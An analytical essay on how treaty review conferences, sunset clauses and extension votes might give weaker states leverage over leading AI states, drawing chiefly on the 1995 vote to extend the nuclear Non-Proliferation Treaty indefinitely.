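# Review conferences, expiry dates and extension votes as leverage over the leading AI states

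## How treaties end, renew and are reviewed

A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. Most treaties include rules on how long they last, when members meet to review them, and how a member may leave. Drafters usually put these rules at the end, among the "final clauses", and scholars long dismissed them as boilerplate.

Review conferences, expiry dates and extension votes could matter a good deal in a treaty on advanced AI. The leading AI states are those whose firms or agencies build the most capable systems, at present the United States and, some months behind, China. They would promise restraint or a share of the benefits, and the other members would promise not to build such systems. These weaker members lack the capability to build them, so they would keep their promise from the first day and then depend on the leaders to keep theirs. No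 court or police force could compel a leading state to comply. The weaker members might still have something the leaders want, such as a vote to renew the treaty or a signature on a review document. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) had a renewal vote and gave it up in 1995 in return for disarmament promises and stronger reviews. Would similar clauses let weaker states hold the leading AI states to an AI treaty?

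### The devices

Most of the examples in the table below come from *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) and *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015).

| Device | How it works | Example | If the members cannot agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review conference | Members meet at intervals to assess whether everyone is carrying out the treaty, usually by consensus and without power to end it | NPT members meet every five years | The treaty continues |
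| Sunset clause | The treaty, or one duty in it, ends on a set date unless the members renew it | New START, the 2010 US-Russian arms treaty, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years | It lapses |
| Positive-vote renewal | Successive fixed periods, each of which begins only if the members vote for it | In November 1994 the UN Security Council voted to prolong its mission in Somalia to a set date | It lapses |
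| Automatic rollover | Successive fixed periods, each of which begins unless the members vote to stop it | Many bilateral agreements extend tacitly when the first term runs out | It continues |
| Withdrawal clause | One member may leave, usually after notice and sometimes with stated reasons | The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave over "extraordinary events" that jeopardised its supreme interests | The leaver needs no agreement; a treaty with many members normally continues for the rest |

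In an extension vote, a treaty's members decide whether it will continue and for how long, as the NPT's members did in 1995. An escape clause is milder than a withdrawal clause because it lets a member temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty.

Helfer reports that most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties tend to require reasons, but they generally let the departing state judge whether those reasons are sufficient. A departingState remains bound by the treaty during the notice period, and it remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. Because it can still revoke its notice during that period, the other parties have time to bargain with it.

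### The general law on ending a treaty

When a treaty has no clause on a point, or a member breaks the treaty, states fall back on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980). Under Article 54, a treaty may end, or a member may leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 allows a member to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The member must give at least twelve months' notice.

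The vague phrase about the treaty's "nature" was a compromise, as Helfer recounts. In 1963, Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, proposed sorting treaties by kind. States could leave an agreement on technical or scientific cooperation, but a disarmament treaty would continue indefinitely. The Commission split over his list. An AI treaty without an exit clause could fit either of these categories, depending on whether its members saw it as scientific cooperation or arms control. North Korea faced the same uncertainty in 1997, when it tried to leave a human rights covenant that has no exit clause. In the UN Secretary-General's view, it needed the consent of every other party to withdraw. North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant in 2000.

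Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on material breach, looks like the natural remedy for a weaker party when the leading states do not meet their obligations. A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty with many members, the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member except the violator may also suspend its own duties if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach radically changes every member's position. A treaty on mutual restraint reasonably fits that description.

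In practice the remedy is weak. The complaining state has to show that the leader violated an essential provision, and leaders tend to word their own promises loosely. It must give notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If the other side objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If a year passes without one, the conciliation procedure that follows produces only a non-binding report. A state that completes this process gains only the right to stop abstaining from advanced AI, which is worth little if it could not have built it anyway.

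Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, knowing the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or acquiesces through its conduct. On a plain reading, weaker parties could therefore lose that right by voting to renew a treaty they know a leading state is breaching. They would do well to reserve the right in the same decision.

Article 62, on changed circumstances, offers even less of a way out. A state may rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. The parties to an AI treaty could hardly claim that they had not foreseen a jump in AI capability, since that prospect would be their main reason for signing.

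When a treaty lapses, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties frees its members from further duties but preserves the rights and legal situations they created while it was in force. A state that has gone ten years without its own AI industry also cannot recover that time.

### How common the clauses are, and what states use them for

Nearly all treaties have an escape clause, a withdrawal clause or a limited duration. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In this sample, 19 percent of agreements have escape clauses and 70 percent have withdrawal clauses, according to her *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016). Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent,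 have neither clause and no limit on their duration. The typical agreement has an end date. *The Continent of International Law*, also by Koremenos, puts the share with end dates at over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

Security agreements, probably the treaties most similar to one on AI restraint, may be less likely than others to include an exit clause. Helfer cites a smaller sample of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of those treaties were bilateral, so I would not rely on these figures for a treaty with a hundred members.

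Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats end dates as insurance against events beyond states' control that change who gains from a treaty after they sign it. A government that fears being stuck in a bad bargain may accept a fixed term where it would refuse a permanent commitment. Her model predicts more fixed terms where uncertainty and aversion to risk are greater, and fewer where such terms are more burdensome, and the sample supported these predictions. If she is right, weaker parties also have a reason to like fixed terms, because leading states may promise more for ten years than for ever. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have stayed out of the 1962 coffee agreement if it had had no end date.

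The coffee agreement is also her best example of renewal dates changing how shares were divided. It set export quotas, which also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted room to increase theirs. They settled on a limited term, and between the 1962 and 1983 agreements Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. But that shift followed changes in the coffee market. Members of an AI treaty who had agreed not to build up their capability would have no more of it at each renewal, while the leaders might have a great deal more. Renegotiation could then easily favour the leaders.

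Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state that expects to grow more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make exit harder. By this reasoning, leading AI states that expect their lead to widen would want easy exits for themselves. Koremenos gives an example in which renewal also favoured the strong state: the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries under a series of short agreements, and could use the prospect of another agreement, or the threat of none, to get what it wanted on foreign policy. Koremenos's theory explains why states of every size seek insurance, but it does not show that weak states can use an end date to make strong states keep their promises.

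### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. A review conference is an occasion for voice, and a withdrawal clause is a right of exit. An extension vote combines them, since members make their complaints when the whole treaty could end.

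States rarely go as far as leaving. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) counts close to 500 exits since 1914, including suspensions as well as withdrawals, across 198 states and 534 organisations, with no rise over time. States often leave after failing to change an institution from within, and the book describes exit as brinkmanship, in which the leaver tries to convince the others that losing a member would be worse than changing the institution. Leaving damages a state's reputation and makes other states less likely to sign treaties with it. In economic organisations, though, the book finds that the material costs of withdrawal were limited on average.

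The threat to leave works best for states that others cannot do without. Helfer's examples mostly involve the United States. In the 1970s and 1980s it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, withdrew its funding, and rejoined after pressing the other members to change their behaviour. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old world trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization, so that developing countries had to accept the whole package of new obligations. Senegal had a serious complaint but no budget contribution or large market to withdraw when it renounced two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971. It argued that the conventions profited wealthier and better-equipped states. Britain replied that they did not permit unilateral exit and refused to recognise the move.

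### Why the default outcome matters

The default outcome is what happens in law if the members fail to agree, and it determines which side has to win votes. In the UN Security Council, for example, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Sanctions with no end date stay in force until the Council decides otherwise, and any permanent member can veto that decision. One state can therefore keep a measure in force after nearly everyone else has stopped wanting it, which the legal scholar David Caron called the "reverse veto". If the same sanctions have a sunset clause, one permanent member can make them expire by vetoing an extension.

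The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, and Western governments feared that if Iran cheated they would never get the votes to restore them. As Galbraith explains, Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore let any state in the deal notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within thirty days to continue the relief. A veto, which could otherwise have blocked the return of sanctions, could now ensure it. Galbraith breaks such a trigger into three parts: who may use it, what they must believe or show, and how long it takes to work. She also expects a state that holds the trigger to gain bargaining power while the deal is running, since the others have reason to keep it content.

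Drafters of an AI treaty face the same choice. If the treaty lapses unless every member agrees to renew it, any member can end it, including a leading state that no longer wants it. If a majority can renew it, the weaker parties have enough votes to grant or refuse renewal, though a leading state can still leave afterwards if the treaty has a withdrawal clause. Letting the treaty lapse by default favours whichever side is less concerned about losing it, which may well be the leading states.

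### A test of leverage

Suppose the treaty is worth P to a weaker party if the leading states meet their obligations and N if they do not, and that the party's position is worth L if the treaty lapses. P is usually the largest of the three. L includes the value of everything the party could do once the treaty no longer binds it, such as building its own systems or making a separate deal with one of the leading states.

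Suppose the leaders are not complying with the treaty and the party threatens that it will certainly refuse to renew it. If the leaders still don't comply, the party must choose between a treaty they ignore (N) and no treaty (L). The threat is credible only if L is greater than N. If, purely for illustration, the party values a treaty the leaders comply with (P) at 10, N at 6 and L at 2, then the ignored treaty is still worth more to it than no treaty, perhaps because it restrains the party's neighbours. The leaders can therefore expect the party to renew.

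A refusal that only risks lapse is easier to believe. Say the weaker parties withhold their votes, and the standoff ends either with the leaders performing or, with probability q, in lapse. The party can expect (1 − q)P + qL from holding out and N from renewing quietly. Holding out pays when

q < (P − N) / (P − L)

With the illustrative numbers, the limit is 4/8, so the weaker party should hold out if it thinks the chance of lapse is below one half. If lapse were much worse, say L = −6, the limit would fall to one quarter. The formula sets the limit too high because it leaves out the possibility that the party backs down and renews with nothing gained. Once that possibility is included, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of winning performance is more than (N − L)/(P − N) times the chance of lapse. With P = 10, N = 6 and L = 2, the multiple is one, so performance has to be likelier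 than lapse.

Ellsberg (1968) argues in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that a threat starts out implausible because carrying it out would also hurt whoever makes it. His remedies include binding oneself irrevocably and leaving the other side unsure what would be rational. A sunset clause partly binds the weaker parties, since the treaty then lapses without any action from them. A vote among a hundred governments, each with its own P, N and L, may create some of the uncertainty.

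Even if the weaker parties would dare to let the treaty lapse, the leader will perform its obligations only if it expects to lose more from lapse than from performing. A leader that sees a one in four chance of lapse if it fails to perform will do so only if lapse would hurt it more than four times as much as performing. A leading AI state may gain very little from the abstention of countries that could not build advanced AI anyway, but it may gain a lot from the restraint of the other leading state. A weaker party whose vote could end that restraint would therefore have something to bargain with.

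## The 1995 vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, promise not to pass such weapons on or help others make them. All other members promise never to acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every member will negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, points out that the treaty also provides no inspection of the nuclear-weapon states.

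The treaty did, however, give the non-nuclear-weapon states a scheduled decision on its future. Article X.2 required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so a state's absence had the same effect as a vote against every proposal.

### Where the 25-year limit came from

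The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty, and both wanted it to be permanent. Their separate drafts of 1965 and identical drafts of August 1967 had no end date. The Americans expected a review conference after five years to satisfy everyone else. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes a US briefing paper of February 1967 on this point. The United States had told some allies that they could use the conference to ask the nuclear-weapon states whether the treaty was leading towards disarmament.

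Several European governments wanted the treaty to have a limited term as well as a review. *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, a 1989 article by Thomas Graham, describes Italy's proposal of October 1967 that the treaty run for a set number of years and then renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that changing conditions would burst. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and preferred a term of five to ten years. The Acronym Institute adds that Italy, Germany and Sweden wanted to keep the option of building their own nuclear weapons if the treaty failed to stop others.

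Switzerland had a different reason for proposing a fixed period followed by a conference on renewal. It argued that the non-nuclear-weapon states could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear-weapon states made no progress on limiting arms. The Soviet Union opposed letting states leave easily at the end of the first term. In January 1968 the two superpowers agreed on a 25-year term followed by a conference on renewal.

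Most of these objections fit Koremenos's account of fixed terms as insurance against an uncertain future. Only the Swiss treated the end date as a way to make the strong states keep their promises. By 1995 the European governments had dropped their opposition. Onderco attributes this partly to American military assistance and protection, and partly to a growing view in Europe that nuclear weapons were undesirable. Most of the states that now wanted to use the date as leverage belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a loose grouping of developing countries that included more than a hundred NPT members. Their main complaint was the lack of disarmament.

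### The options in 1995

In April 1995 the South African diplomat Peter Goosen showed his government a chart of five ways to extend the treaty. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, by his colleague Jean du Preez (2026), describes the chart. Most of the backers listed below for these options come from *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, by Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, who was the conference's president, and Rydell (2005).

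| Option | How it would work | Who backed it | If members later failed to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indefinite extension | The treaty becomes permanent, with no further vote | The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Canada and most European states | It continues |
| One fixed period | The treaty runs for one more term and then ends | Nigeria, in the opening debate | It lapses |
| Automatic rollover | Each new period begins unless a majority votes to stop it | Indonesia and a group of like-minded non-aligned states, with 25-year periods | It continues |
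| Positive-vote renewal | Each new period begins only if a majority votes for it | South African foreign ministry officials until April 1995, with 15-year periods | It lapses |
| Conditional renewal | Each review conference sets and checks conditions, such as progress on disarmament | Nobody submitted this version; Mexico proposed permanence together with a list of disarmament goals | It depends on the conditions |

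Venezuela had earlier suggested a 25-year extension followed by another conference like the one in 1995.

The treaty could have lapsed through disagreement only if it had been extended for a single fixed period or made renewable by a positive vote. Neither option was among the three proposals that governments formally submitted, which came from Canada (indefinite extension), Mexico and Indonesia. Indonesia's proposal was the main alternative to permanence, and its supporters included some of the sharpest critics of the nuclear-weapon states. It would have renewed the treaty automatically in 2020 unless a majority of all the parties voted to stop it. Malaysia, a co-sponsor, told the conference that the proposal would "in effect" have provided indefinite extension while giving members a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear-weapon states' performance.

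Conditional renewal also had a legal problem. Graham argued that Article X.2 let the conference decide only how long to extend the treaty. Substantive new conditions would require an amendment, and every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve any amendment. On this reading, a majority could limit how long the treaty lasted, but could not make its continuation depend on disarmament without the consent of the states that would have to disarm.

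### What would a deadlock have meant?

Article X.2 does not specify what happens if the conference reaches no decision. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise. The text let the conference choose only how to extend the treaty, so members could vote for one last fixed period but could not end the treaty immediately. He also cited the drafting history. In 1968 Egypt had said it could accept the clause only if the clause could not "in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" after 25 years.

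In 1988 India, which had never joined the treaty, and Nigeria, a member, both said at the UN that it would expire in 1995. The scholar Georges Fischer had concluded from the drafting record that a majority could end it after 25 years. Graham thought this was compatible with his own view, since a majority could choose a short final term. Many people nevertheless feared that a deadlocked conference would leave the treaty's legal force in doubt.

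Graham's reading fits the wording better, but he was hardly neutral, since he later led the American campaign to make the treaty permanent. A government that wanted to be free of the treaty could also have argued that the clause required a decision, and that no state had consented to be bound beyond the first 25 years.

The two readings give the weaker parties very different leverage. If the treaty continued by default, they could refuse every proposal at little risk, but the nuclear-weapon states would also have lost little. The ban on new nuclear powers would still have applied, only without the assurance of permanence. If the treaty lapsed by default, the threat to refuse would have been much more serious for the nuclear-weapon states, but also harder to believe. Lapse would have freed each member's neighbours to build weapons, so most members probably preferred even a neglected treaty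 to none (N above L in the earlier test of leverage).

The Acronym Institute's observers saw this dilemma at the conference. Most non-nuclear-weapon states regarded the periodic decision as their only leverage over the nuclear-weapon states but also thought a stable, long-lasting treaty vital to their own security, so they "simultaneously wanted and feared" the power to bring it down. Uncertainty about the default probably helped them somewhat, because the nuclear-weapon states could not be sure that Graham's reading would hold.

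### Counting a vote that never took place

Du Preez puts the majority needed to extend the treaty at 89. Dhanapala and Rydell count 178 parties, which would make the majority 90. About 175 of them attended.

Supporters of a permanent extension were short of votes for much of the year before the conference. Barely half the parties came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994, according to *Extending the NPT* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), a record of a 2018 meeting of diplomats who had taken part in the negotiations. Western diplomats told their capitals that they did not have enough support. Because absences counted against them, they urged states to attend as well as to support permanence. Just before the conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, people keeping count found a bare majority committed to permanence.

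By 5 May, the deadline for proposals, Canada had collected 103 sponsors for indefinite extension, and eight more joined later, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Indonesia's proposal began with 11 sponsors and ended with 14. Canada's text would have passed easily if all its sponsors had voted for it. Without votes from other states, it would have fallen short of the required 90 votes if 14 of the original sponsors, or 22 of the full 111, had defected.

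Du Preez thinks many non-aligned signatories would have voted for a rollover instead. Several told him and his colleagues privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups reviewed public statements and found 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension, with about 92 favouring alternatives or undecided. That survey may understate support for permanent extension, because it groups undecided states with opponents and counts only unconditional support. The Acronym Institute counted 116 statements in the opening debate, of which 35 called for indefinite and unconditional extension, another 44 called for indefinite extension without using the word "unconditional", and only three opposed indefinite extension outright.

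Dhanapala consulted every delegation that had not declared a position and concluded that a majority favored permanence. He also found a strong desire for more disarmament, and thought Mexico's proposal appealed to many sponsors of Canada's. Permanence would probably have won, though perhaps narrowly and after more than one ballot. Its supporters worried about a narrow win because the NPT has limited means of verification and relies heavily on states accepting it as legitimate. A treaty made permanent against the wishes of 80 members would have been a weaker barrier to new nuclear powers.

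Delegates also disagreed about how to vote. Non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect them from pressure, while Western and eastern European states wanted an open one. US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that secrecy would undermine the "democratic spirit" of the process. Delegates agreed to vote on all proposals at once and, if none won, eventually drop the least popular, but they never agreed on secrecy. After the decision, Malaysia said that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome, and Nigeria said that several other states would have supported rolling 25-year periods in a free and fair vote. Neither claim can be tested now, but both sides evidently expected some governments to vote differently if Washington could not see how they voted.

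### The campaign for permanence

The nuclear-weapon states made several concessions before the conference opened. The most important concerned a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which non-aligned states had demanded for decades. The United States supported negotiations on a ban and dropped its demand for a clause letting members leave after ten years. On 6 April, Britain and France gave up their proposed exemption for safety tests. On 11 April, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which dealt with assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states about nuclear attack. Britain also announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998.

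Alongside these general concessions, American, French, Australian and other diplomats visited capitals around the world to put pressure on individual governments, sometimes bringing trade representatives. The Acronym Institute reports that only about 60 countries had nuclear facilities and programmes, so the length of the treaty was a remote concern for many non-aligned members. They were happy to promise support in return for trading favours and aid. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, whose delegation collected the signatures, said afterwards that "of course pressure was applied".

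Participants at the 2018 meeting recalled that the White House contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela, which had both proposed alternatives, and asked Mexico to silence the head of its delegation and Venezuela to remove its own. Mexico was in a currency crisis and in a poor position to resist. Its ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, a veteran advocate of disarmament, was unusually subdued at the conference. Venezuela's ambassador left before the end.

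The American strategy depended on keeping the Non-Aligned Movement from adopting a common position. Graham wrote in his memoirs that no option could have prevailed against coordinated opposition from the movement. Its foreign ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, on 25–27 April, during the second week of the conference. South Africa and Benin argued there for making the treaty permanent, and the ministers failed to agree.

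The majority rule had made this strategy possible. The nuclear-weapon states needed 90 votes and could seek them first from governments that would accept smaller concessions, so they did not have to satisfy the members that cared most about disarmament. A right to vote on renewal can therefore benefit each member that holds it without doing much to enforce the obligation the members hoped to enforce. In an AI treaty, a leading state could similarly offer computing power or market access to enough individual governments to win renewal while neglecting its main promises.

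### How South Africa changed its mind

South Africa had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991. In September 1994 the chair of a preparatory meeting asked it for a legal analysis of the extension options. Goosen presented the analysis in January 1995. It included the idea of extending the treaty for successive periods, each requiring a positive vote. Other delegations mistook this idea for official South African policy. Some liked it because the treaty could in principle last forever, while non-nuclear-weapon states would keep a means of pressing for disarmament.

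In February du Preez drafted a memorandum recommending that South Africa adopt the idea, with 15-year periods. He advised his government not to reveal its position too early, so that it could mediate between the two camps. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, never formally approved the memorandum.

Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, called a meeting on 1 and 2 April. Nzo preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty wanted a single fixed period. Mbeki rejected both. He regarded freedom from nuclear annihilation as akin to a basic human right, and thought the treaty too important to put at risk. South Africa would support a permanent extension, together with a set of principles that carried moral weight but did not threaten the treaty's existence. Goosen and du Preez wrote the first version overnight.

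President Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had both written to President Nelson Mandela in February to ask for his support. Du Preez says that the letters led to the April meeting but did not determine its outcome, and that he found no evidence of American pressure on Mbeki. As a member of the delegation, Du Preez has an interest in that account. South Africa also needed good relations with the United States at the time, so its own judgment and its economic interests supported the same decision.

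Participants also dispute who thought of the principles. At the 2018 meeting, the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky said that he and Goosen first discussed them at a pool table in an English manor house and drafted them together the day before the conference. Minty replied that the principles came from an internal South African debate, and that no diplomat had authority to hold such talks with Canada.

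Mbeki's reasoning is among the best evidence of how much a renewal vote is worth to a weaker party. His government had studied positive-vote renewal closely and knew that it offered leverage over the nuclear-weapon states, but gave up the option because it would not risk the treaty ending. Nzo told the conference on 19 April that termination was unacceptable, whether through conditions or a fixed period. Instead, he offered the principles as a "yardstick" for judging every member's conduct.

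### What the package contained

Dhanapala asked the South Africans to turn their proposals into drafts, which he then negotiated with a group of about 25 delegations. He had preferred an automatic 25-year rollover but believed a divided vote would damage the treaty. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, pressed for explicit links between the documents, and Indonesia had specific objectives added to the principles.

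On 11 May the conference adopted three decisions and a resolution without a vote. The texts from the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) provided for the following:

- **A stronger review process.** Review conferences would continue every five years and would "look forward as well as back". A preparatory committee would normally meet for ten working days in each of the three preceding years, and would discuss how to carry out the treaty as well as procedure.
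- **Principles and Objectives.** Members set out 20 paragraphs on disarmament, inspections, civilian nuclear energy and other subjects. They called for completion of a test-ban treaty no later than 1996, and for immediate negotiations on ending production of the material used in nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states were to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts to reduce nuclear weapons globally", with elimination as the ultimate goal.
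- **Indefinite extension.** The treaty would continue indefinitely because a majority of its members supported this.
- **A resolution on the Middle East.** It called on all states in the region that had not joined the NPT to do so, and to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The wording of the extension decision allowed opponents to let it pass without endorsing it. In *The NPT in 1995*, Kimball and Rydell (2020) write that there was "a consensus that a majority existed". Malaysia, Nigeria, Egypt and Syria stated their objections immediately afterwards.

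Of these documents, only the extension was legally binding. Dhanapala called the other two decisions "politically binding" and insisted he did not mean they were optional. Iran described the result as a "conditional indefinite extension". The five nuclear-weapon states had taken care to prevent that interpretation, and nothing in the text makes the treaty's continuation depend on the Principles and Objectives. Members who judged that the nuclear-weapon states had broken their promises could say so at the next review conference, but they could not reopen the question of duration.

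Under the Principles and Objectives, non-nuclear-weapon states would also have to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities to receive new supplies of certain nuclear materials and equipment. The disarmament paragraphs were less exact, setting a deadline for the test ban but no timetable or number for reductions in existing arsenals. Malaysia said that it and like-minded countries had sought specific, time-bound disarmament measures, and that the nuclear-weapon states, "seemingly confident of numbers", had refused.

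The Middle East resolution shows a different kind of leverage. Fourteen Arab states had proposed a text that named Israel, which had not joined the NPT and had nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. Egypt knew it could not stop indefinite extension, but it could threaten to call a vote, which nearly everyone by then wanted to avoid. The United States would not accept a text that named Israel and Egypt refused to sponsor a version without the name, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored that version themselves. Egypt had obtained a resolution on its own determination, though a weaker one than it wanted, because the leading states valued unanimity.

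### Who won?

Dhanapala told the closing session that there were no winners or losers and that the treaty had won. He and Rydell wrote that the western and eastern groups obtained permanence without legal conditions, while the non-aligned states recovered some of their lost leverage through the review process and the new yardsticks. He was defending his own work, but he had not initially supported permanence. The nuclear-weapon states also probably would not have agreed to the package if they had thought a bare majority was enough.

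Onderco gives more weight to the partners the United States worked through. Canada collected signatures, European governments lobbied capitals, and South Africa made permanent extension respectable among non-aligned states. Many of the diplomats already knew one another from seminars run by a non-governmental programme on non-proliferation, whose chairman, Ben Sanders, helped Dhanapala draft the extension decision. This account explains how Washington built its majority better than it shows whether the other side got a fair deal. Onderco and Nuti's volume gives a more favourable view of the deal, describing significant concessions by the leading powers to regional ones, though it accepts that there was some arm-twisting.

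On a harsher reading, 1995 was a near-total American victory. After the Soviet collapse, non-aligned states could no longer play the superpowers against each other, and Washington could press them one at a time. The non-aligned states gave up their only scheduled opportunity to limit the treaty's life in return for a package of unenforceable promises that, on this view, mainly let them save face.

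The text of the package supports much of this. The United States obtained the duration it wanted, without conditions, and accepted few obligations that it had not already decided to accept. The nuclear-weapon states also had their own reasons to want a test ban, since it makes it harder for new states to develop advanced weapons. The strongest evidence is that, according to participants at the 2018 meeting, the United States had been willing to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states, but never needed to offer it. The final text says only that members should consider "further steps" on such assurances. The weaker parties had apparently settled for less than they could have had, although China's reluctance to change its own position on the assurances might have prevented an agreement anyway.

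"Near-total" is still a slight overstatement. Western governments had lacked a majority for months, and had concluded before the conference that they would need to offer something in return. The approaching decision gave them a reason to settle their positions on testing and security assurances by April 1995. It is uncertain how much of this they would have done anyway, since the end of the Cold War also encouraged such steps. The vote seems to have brought some concessions forward and helped produce a promise on testing with a deadline, but it did not get the nuclear-weapon states to accept a schedule for giving up their weapons. Once the treaty was permanent, whether they kept their other promises depended on the review conferences.

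The effects of American power and of disunity in the Non-Aligned Movement are hard to separate, because Washington worked to keep the movement divided. Still, the movement had more than a hundred members in the treaty, enough to decide the vote. It met too late, had no agreed alternative to indefinite extension, and included many governments with little interest in the outcome. A group of weaker parties that agreed on its demands a year before a renewal vote might have done better under the same rules.

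### Would a later vote have helped?

Du Preez accepts that making the treaty permanent "eroded the leverage built into Article X", but he doubts that keeping the vote would have served the treaty well. If members had chosen 25-year periods, they would have faced the next decision at the tenth review conference, which was due in 2020 but met in 2022. He writes that, given how badly that conference went, agreement on another period "may have been impossible", and that one can only speculate about the consequences.

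Under positive-vote renewal, the treaty could have ended as a result. This is a serious argument against such clauses, because nobody in 1995 could choose the political conditions of 2022. But it is less decisive than it looks, because an extension under Article X.2 needed only a majority, while a single state can block a review conference's final document. Members that could not agree on a text about disarmament or a current war might still have found 90 or 100 votes to keep the ban on new nuclear powers. The risk of the treaty lapsing might also have made the nuclear-weapon states more accommodating beforehand, as it seems to have done in 1995.

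The length of the periods would also have mattered. The 15-year periods in du Preez's memorandum would have put the first vote in 2010, when members agreed on a final document, and the second in 2025. Under Indonesia's automatic rollover, a failed conference in 2022 would not have ended the treaty. But few non-nuclear-weapon states would have wanted to vote to end it, and the nuclear-weapon states would have known that.

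## What the NPT review conferences delivered after 1995

Once the treaty was permanent, the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer threaten to withhold renewal, but they still had the review process and the promises in the Principles and Objectives. Shortly before the first review under the new rules, Dhanapala (2000) denied in *The NPT at a Crossroads* that the extension had been unconditional. He saw review conferences as a way for members to confirm periodically "that a deal is, indeed, a deal". Members have since held six of these conferences, and only those of 2000 and 2010 produced a substantive agreement.

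### How a review works

The five-yearly conferences usually last four weeks and take place in New York, after preparatory committee sessions in Vienna, Geneva and New York. VCDNP (2023), an explainer from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes the usual procedure. After several days of opening speeches, three main committees take up the work. The first covers disarmament and security assurances, the second non-proliferation and regional questions, and the third civilian nuclear energy. Smaller bodies discuss particular disputes, such as the Middle East. Each main committee is supposed to send an agreed report to the conference president by the end of the third week, and the president combines the reports into one final document during the last week.

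VCDNP found that none of the committees had adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even when members are close to agreement on nuclear energy, they hold back because they do not want to settle one subject while others remain open. The president then has to negotiate nearly everything in the final days, sometimes with a group of 15 to 25 selected governments, and the states outside that group resent it.

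Members have treated consensus as a requirement for a final document, although the rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Tariq Rauf, who attended NPT meetings for decades as a Canadian delegate and as an IAEA official, explains in *Is Past Prologue?* (2023) that the 1975 rules call for every effort to reach consensus on substantive matters but do not define the word. In practice, it means that nobody objects.

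Every member therefore has a veto, and Iran's is formally equal to that of the United States. The vetoes have unequal effects because the treaty's existing obligations stay in force when a document is blocked. A nuclear-weapon state that objects to criticism of its arsenal can block the document and keep the arsenal, while the treaty still forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to build one. A non-nuclear-weapon state that blocks a document it considers too weak remains bound by all its old obligations. Its veto gives it leverage only if the nuclear-weapon states want the document, for example because it would support tougher inspections or criticise a suspected cheat. In an AI treaty, a similar rule would let each leading state demand changes to the assessment of its own conduct.

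### The fate of the 1995 promises

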